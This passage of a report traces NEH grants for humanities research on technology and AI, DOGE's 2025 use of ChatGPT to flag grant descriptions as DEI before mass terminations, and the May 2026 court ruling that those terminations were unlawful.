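If AI takes over such work, fewer people will become excellent, and those who do will more often have families who can support them. This could happen even if AI never equals the best artists. But AI also lets a beginner with no budget attempt a project that once needed a studio. Interviews with established workers and union officials cannot show which effect is larger. Kent's interviews with famous artists might add something, because famous artists are the people who would be spared if Altman is right.

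Petre and Ticona also argue that employers may adopt AI even where it works badly. They draw on institutional isomorphism, a concept from a 1983 paper by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. Organizations facing uncertainty and poorly understood technology copy one another, and eventually take the copied practice for granted whether or not it helps. Sam Wheeler, who directs the Writers Guild of America East, told them that media companies fought hard against AI protections in union contracts even when they seemed to have no concrete plans for the technology.

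A simpler explanation fits Wheeler's observation at least as well. A company that does not know how it will use a tool has good reason to keep its options open, and would resist restrictions even if no competitor had bought the tool. Imitation would be a better explanation if companies kept paying for AI that their own staff found useless. Larry Cohen, a television writer on the guild's AI task force, suggests something of the kind when he calls AI's performance in practice "mediocre". But his comment is at least a year old, and models have improved considerably since, which makes pointless adoption less likely and the loss of entry-level jobs more likely.

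### Robots as slaves

Duane, a literary scholar, and Dyson, a political scientist, proposed a podcast series and book chapters on how stories of slavery and servitude affect the way people think about AI. They ask why people so readily picture an intelligent machine as a servant, whereas Schwitzgebel objects to building a contented servant like Klara.

In November 2024, three months after the grant began, UConn Popcast, which Dyson hosts, started a series on AI and popular culture. The available episode descriptions do not mention NEH, but the subject and timing suggest that the grant paid for this series. The first episode discusses Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. The second is about *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot" and, according to the podcast, began the genre of the AI uprising. The word comes from the Czech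 *robota*, the forced labor that serfs owed their lords. A later episode, *Thinking Machines*, discusses whether robots will have rights and what metaphors could replace that of the slave if it is unacceptable.

Even if a machine without feelings cannot be wronged by a metaphor, the slave metaphor could still do harm. It could accustom people to giving orders to something that talks like a person, or make slavery seem a natural arrangement with the wrong victims. It also calls to mind stories about slaves, in which the masters usually fear a revolt. If popular fear of AI comes partly from those stories, people may be wrongly picturing the danger as resentment and revenge. The history of those stories does not show how dangerous AI is, however. The usual technical argument for the risk concerns systems that pursue badly chosen goals, which requires no resentment.

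### Algorithms inside Pennsylvania's prisons

Leonard advises scholars to study particular systems, because the term "AI" covers too much and will probably not last. The Bucknell team of Massaro, a geographer, Mir, a computer scientist, and Ryan, a mathematician, had been doing so for years. They mainly study the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool (PACT), which the state uses to set prisoners' custody levels.

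Most research on algorithms in criminal justice concerns bail, sentencing and parole, where a judge or board makes a visible decision. The team's *Analyzing a Carceral Algorithm used by the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections* (2021) argues that algorithms used during imprisonment deserve more attention because they shape prisoners' daily lives. PACT affects a prisoner's chances of further discipline and whether they can complete required programs. According to *Faculty Colloquium*, a talk at Bucknell about the research, the parole algorithm then uses these experiences as variables. A classification made early in a sentence can therefore affect when the person gets out.

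This is hard to detect from official records. Suppose prisoners at two custody levels each break rules ten times a year. Staff notice two of those violations at the lower level and four at the stricter level, where they watch more closely. The records will show twice as much misconduct at the stricter level, so the classification will look accurate and prisoners there will look like worse candidates for parole, even though both groups behaved the same.

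The team planned to compare 30 years of state data on 280,000 people with interviews of current and former prisoners (Bucknell Magazine, *Google Award Fuels Study of Bias in Prison Decision-making*). Google gave them $60,000 for a year's work (Ferlazzo, 2022, *Google Award Fuels Bucknell Study on Prison Decision-making*). DOT then gave them $149,251 to study how such tools affect prisoners' lives inside and outside Pennsylvania's state system.

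In an essay on "counterdata", information that challenges an official account, Massaro, Mir and colleagues (2024) show what interviews might add. The essay appeared within days of the award, so it did not result from the grant. Mosley, one of its four authors, is a Black man from central Pennsylvania who went to prison after a plea deal and a probation violation. He and his co-authors ask whether a positive drug test during probation is a failure by the man on probation, his probation officer, or the program that was supposed to rehabilitate him. Official data normally record it only as the man's failure.

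Interviews can reveal violations that staff ignored, or classes that a prisoner asked for and could not get. They are less reliable for showing how common these problems are, since people who agree to talk may differ from those who do not. If PACT assigns custody levels by adding up points, as its name suggests, the team's large data set might allow a stronger test, comparing prisoners who scored just above a cutoff with those just below it, who should be similar. If those above the cutoff later collected more violations and waited longer for parole, the custody level itself would be the likely cause.

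## The third round, the terminations and the court ruling, 2025 to 2026

Scholars submitted proposals for the third DOT competition in September 2024. While they waited for an answer, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation, terminated 30 of the program's existing grants. These were part of a mass termination in which more than 1,400 grantees received notices between April 1 and April 3, 2025, for grants worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon, who heard the resulting lawsuit, called it the largest mass termination of awarded grants in NEH's history.

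The American Historical Association's *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) is the fullest account of how DOGE selected the grants, and it summarizes emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. It gives the plaintiffs' version, but it cites a document or witness for each point, and McMahon based her ruling on evidence she considered undisputed.

### How DOGE chose the grants

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to report which grantees had received money to promote diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "environmental justice". In February Bobley, as NEH's chief information officer, had staff review every award since 2021. They rated each one high, medium or low for promoting DEI, or "N/A" if they saw no risk.

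Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh, first met NEH's leaders on March 12. Neither had worked in government before, and Fox had no experience judging humanities research. He had already searched the descriptions of NEH grants for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", but not for "white" or "heterosexual". He had put some of the results on a list of "Craziest Grants".

After the meeting, Fox obtained the staff ratings. He counted every grant the staff had flagged as DEI. He gave ChatGPT the description of each of the 1,162 grants marked N/A and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies published the full prompt in its guide to the court exhibits, ACLS (2026). Fox did not define DEI or check how ChatGPT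 interpreted the term.

The words "at all" make the question very broad. Most humanities projects concern some group of people or give somebody access to something, so a model looking for a connection will usually find one. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT answered yes for new heating and ventilation equipment at the High Point Museum, on the grounds that better preservation would help provide "greater access to diverse audiences".

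Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and identified 1,057 grants as "DEI". On April 1 Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, objected that the projects his staff had marked N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations beside them. He argued that NEH had no reason to cancel a grant if the explanation showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his argument.

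A "no" from ChatGPT would probably not have saved many grants. Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed about 400 Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and presumed them wasteful unless they matched the new administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants survived. The American Historical Association's *NEH Grants* (2026) includes one list of 29 grants to keep, mostly for scholarly editions, including the papers of George Washington, Abraham Lincoln and Albert Einstein. ChatGPT may therefore have affected the recorded reasons for terminations more than the choice of which grants to end.

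Fox put McDonald's name on the termination notices and sent them from an account outside NEH's official email system. The notices cited an executive order that did not mention NEH. Bobley later apologized to grantees connected with Dartmouth College, telling them that NEH's staff "didn't realize it was happening".

### Which DOT grants ended

A separate exhibit, the American Historical Association's *NEH Grants* (2026), lists terminated grants to organizations and the unspent money on each. It includes all 19 DOT projects from the second round and 11 of the 16 from the first. Together, these 30 projects had $2,092,648 left, about 69% of their listed funding.

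Another spreadsheet, from the American Historical Association (2026), contains ChatGPT's explanations beside the grant descriptions. It omits names and titles, but the descriptions match 11 DOT grants. The last column below summarizes these explanations, and a dash marks a grant without one.

| Project director(s) | Subject | Unspent | ChatGPT's explanation, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo, Calaguas | Disinformation in Asian diaspora networks | $149,999 | – |
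| Massaro, Mir, Ryan | Algorithms in prisons | $146,101 | Harmful algorithms and the liberation of prisoners |
| Stephany, Karlin, Okamura | New teachers and ChatGPT | $141,252 | – |
| Lapegna, Kunin | Agricultural biotechnology | $140,907 | Prosperity, health and the environment |
| Duane, Dyson | Slavery narratives and AI | $137,974 | – |
| Kang, Becerra Sandoval | Machine listening | $114,242 | – |
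| Henry, Dryer | Technology and water stewardship | $110,311 | – |
| Jennifer Tucker, Hargarten | Firearm safety mechanisms | $106,869 | – |
| Wenc | Life-support technology | $75,000 | "DEI aspects may arise" |
| Kent | Artists and generative AI | $74,999 | Diverse views of artistic autonomy |
| Asaro | AI-powered manipulation | $74,991 | – |
| Hubbert | New groups of gun owners | $74,956 | – |
| Valiani | Precision medicine | $74,880 | – |
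| Wittekind | Fundraising for Myanmar's resistance | $70,855 | Activism and social media profits |
| Vogel | AI in US intelligence | $68,915 | – |
| Friedner, Mills | Cochlear implants | $68,786 | Global views of disability |
| Himmelreich | Data science as a moral practice | $66,748 | Ethical dilemmas in data science |
| Velho | The Arecibo Observatory | $63,274 | – |
| Kim | Online misogyny in South Korea | $57,682 | – |
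| Ticona, Petre | Creative workers and AI | $47,135 | – |
| Garrison | Awareness of being a source of data | $46,273 | – |
| Tubert, Tiehen | Existentialist philosophy and AI | $43,182 | – |
| Diller | Google's first data center | $38,235 | Effects on the environment and local government |
| Sandler, Palmer | Conservation biotechnology | $32,299 | – |
| Branch | Digital technology, war and the state | $24,467 | Technology's effects on politics and governance |
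| Ribeiro Rosa | Indigenous internet access | $21,859 | Digital inequality and Indigenous control of data |
| Ostherr | Computational health care | $13,436 | Patients marginalized by gender or race |
| Ruberg | LGBTQ live streaming | $5,237 | – |
| Florini, O'Neil, Grumbach | TikTok creators and algorithms | $1,035 | – |
| Schrag | The Dulles Corridor Metrorail | $746 | – |

The projects on AI, algorithms and data science had about $917,000 of the unspent money. The terminations also affected other parts of the AI initiative. DOGE's cancellation list includes the University of Richmond's new AI research center. A Rutgers University project on generative AI, funded through Collaborative Research, lost its entire $250,000.

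"Unspent" means that NEH had not yet paid the money out, though some of the work may already have been done. Eleven of the 30 grants had no recorded payments, including the University of Connecticut's, although Dyson's podcast series on AI and popular culture had started five months earlier. The university may have covered costs it had not yet claimed, or the series may not have depended on the grant. Some institutions could also recover costs after termination. The High Point Museum got back about 70% of its award under a termination clause, according to Fortune, so the table probably overstates what some universities lost.

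The exhibits do not show why the 19 grants without an explanation from ChatGPT were terminated. NEH's staff may have flagged each project themselves, or it may have been among the roughly 400 that DOGE presumed wasteful. It seems likely that the staff flagged Ruberg's work on LGBTQ streamers and that DOGE presumed Schrag's history of a railway wasteful, but the termination list does not record a reason for either.

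Five first-round projects, those of Mihailova, Langmead, McDonald, Movahedi-Lankarani and Irving, are not on the list. Their grants may have ended before April 2025, since directors could choose a period shorter than 24 months.

NEH awarded Kuo's grant to the University of Illinois in the first round. In her application, *Transnational Disinformation Networks and Asian Diasporic Politics*, Kuo (2024) requested a grant period from January 2024 to December 2025. The termination list includes a grant with the same title and amount at the University of Wisconsin, with a 2025 award number and a start date of February 2025. NEH probably reissued the grant when Kuo changed universities, so it should not count as a third-round award.

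### One grant step by step

Himmelreich, at Syracuse University, proposed a book identifying the ethical dilemmas in each stage of data science, from collecting and cleaning data to analyzing and communicating it. The project is a good test of the process because its connection to DEI is hard to find.

NEH's staff had evidently marked the project N/A, since the projects with that mark were the ones whose descriptions Fox gave to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's whole explanation was that the project explores ethical dilemmas in data science and aims to show that data science is a moral practice. This summary is accurate, but it gives no reason for connecting the project with DEI. The spreadsheet also omits the "yes" or "no" that should have come before the explanation.

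By McDonald's standard, the grant should have continued. DOGE terminated it anyway, with $66,748 unspent and nine months of the grant period left.

Some of the other explanations are hardly stronger. ChatGPT's explanation for Wenc's history of the ventilator was only that DEI aspects "may arise". For Branch's book on cyberwar and drones, it was that DEI includes understanding how technological change affects governance, a definition broad enough to cover most of political science. The Bucknell team was studying automated classification, which is similar to the method DOGE used to end the study. The team's description at least mentioned "racialized" risk and the liberation of prisoners.

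### The last award

On May 8, 2025, about a month after the terminations, NEH announced $9.55 million for 68 new projects. Only one was a DOT grant, compared with 19 the year before (NEH, 2025). *Grant Awards and Offers, May 2025* (NEH, 2025) lists it as $150,000 to Georgetown University for "Algorithmic Technology and Knowledge Divestment in American Education", directed by Emily Tucker with Antón Barba-Kay as co-director. Tucker and Barba-Kay proposed to examine proprietary educational software that relies on algorithms and large amounts of data, and how its use in US classrooms affects learning. For example, a reading program might choose each pupil's next text from earlier answers. If the company keeps its method secret, a teacher cannot find out why one pupil keeps getting easy texts, and may gradually stop judging which texts suit the pupil. "Knowledge divestment" presumably refers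 to something like this. A DOT grant can last two years, so the main results may not appear before 2027.

NEH did not explain why it made only one award, or mention in the announcement whether reviewers had recommended other applications. It had funded many proposals in the first two rounds, so a shortage of good ones seems an unlikely cause. The same announcement included a grant to the University of Wisconsin–Madison for an undergraduate certificate in AI and data ethics, so the agency was still willing to fund work on AI.

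### The reorganization of NEH

In June 2025 NEH cut two thirds of its workforce. On August 20 it merged seven grantmaking offices and divisions into four new divisions, as NEH (2025) announced:

- Federal/State Partnership, which works with the state humanities councils
- Collections and Infrastructure, which helps institutions preserve their collections and make them available
- Lifelong Learning, which covers public programs and education
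- Research, which funds scholars and research organizations

NEH did not mention ODH or DOT in the announcement. It assigned "developing and using digital tools" to the Division of Research, so that division probably inherited ODH's support for computational methods. NEH did not assign the critical study of technology to any division. If NEH revived DOT, the Division of Research would be the natural place for it.

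The agency had forecast another DOT competition for the autumn of 2025, but it is unclear whether that competition opened. The August announcement promoted other opportunities, most of them connected with the country's 250th anniversary, including a program to fund statues of important Americans. It did not mention the AI initiative.

### The ruling of May 2026

ACLS, the American Historical Association and the Modern Language Association sued NEH and DOGE over the terminations. The Authors Guild and seven individual scholars and writers brought a parallel case. None of the seven had a DOT grant, but they also sued on behalf of a proposed class of other grantees whose grants had been terminated.

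On May 7, 2026, McMahon gave the plaintiffs summary judgment, a decision made without a trial when the essential facts are not in dispute. She held that the mass termination violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no legal authority to carry it out. The plaintiffs had also argued that ending grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary, but she did not base her ruling on that argument.

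The free-speech claim depends on whether a grant supports the government's speech or the scholar's. A government may choose its own message and stop paying people to deliver it. The plaintiffs argued that NEH's money supports scholars' private speech, and that DOGE took the money away because it disliked their viewpoints. NEH's own ban on advocacy differed because it applied to promoting any political position.

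For their equal protection claim, the plaintiffs relied on Fox's testimony that any grant about a particular minority group counted as DEI. They found no case in which ChatGPT had labeled a grant DEI because it concerned white people, men or heterosexuals. This argument would fit DOT projects such as Ribeiro Rosa's study of Indigenous internet access much better than Himmelreich's book, which was not about a minority group. The plaintiffs filed a separate list of grants for this claim, the American Historical Association's *Grants Implicated by Equal Protection Claim* (2026).

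The third ground matters most for DOT as a whole because it does not depend on a project's subject. By law, NEH's Chair must normally wait for the National Council's recommendation before deciding on an application. The Chair can act without it on applications for $30,000 or less if the Council has delegated that power, but every DOT award was larger. McMahon found that when grantees fail to do what they promised, the law lets the Chair consider the failure in later competitions, forbid them to use NEH's name, or require a disclaimer in a publication. Nothing in these provisions lets a new administration revoke grants wholesale because it disagrees with the old one. She concluded from the undisputed evidence that DOGE officials had exercised "decisive authority" over the terminations without any basis in statute.

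The government defended the terminations as a lawful way to carry out the president's directives. He had told agencies to stop funding DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology", and to reduce discretionary spending in line with his priorities. This defense has some merit, since a new administration can reasonably want different projects from the last one, and NEH's leaders often change its priorities for new competitions. The spending directive is also broad enough to cover grants with no link to DEI, such as Schrag's. But a president's right to set priorities does not settle whether DOGE could cancel awards that NEH had already made. The directives were also hard to reconcile with the agency's founding law, which directs NEH to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities.

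### What reinstatement restores

Reinstatement restores only the unspent balance of a terminated grant. It does not help applicants whose awards were still at the offer stage. If reviewers recommended any third-round DOT projects besides the one NEH funded, the ruling would not help the applicants for those projects.

The benefit to DOT grantees therefore varies widely. Himmelreich's project could regain up to $66,748, while Schrag's could regain $746. The total for all 30 grants is at most about $2.09 million, less anything that institutions recovered earlier.

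Seventeen of the 30 grant periods would have ended before the ruling even without the terminations, and the last, for the University of Georgia's work on agricultural biotechnology, was due to end on September 30, 2026. Restored funds are therefore of little use to scholars unless NEH also extends the time for spending them. Many projects also depended on research assistants, leave from teaching or agreements with interviewees, which a university may not be able to arrange again a year later.

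McMahon's court is a trial court, so the government could appeal the ruling. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether it did, or how many DOT grantees have been able to use their restored money.
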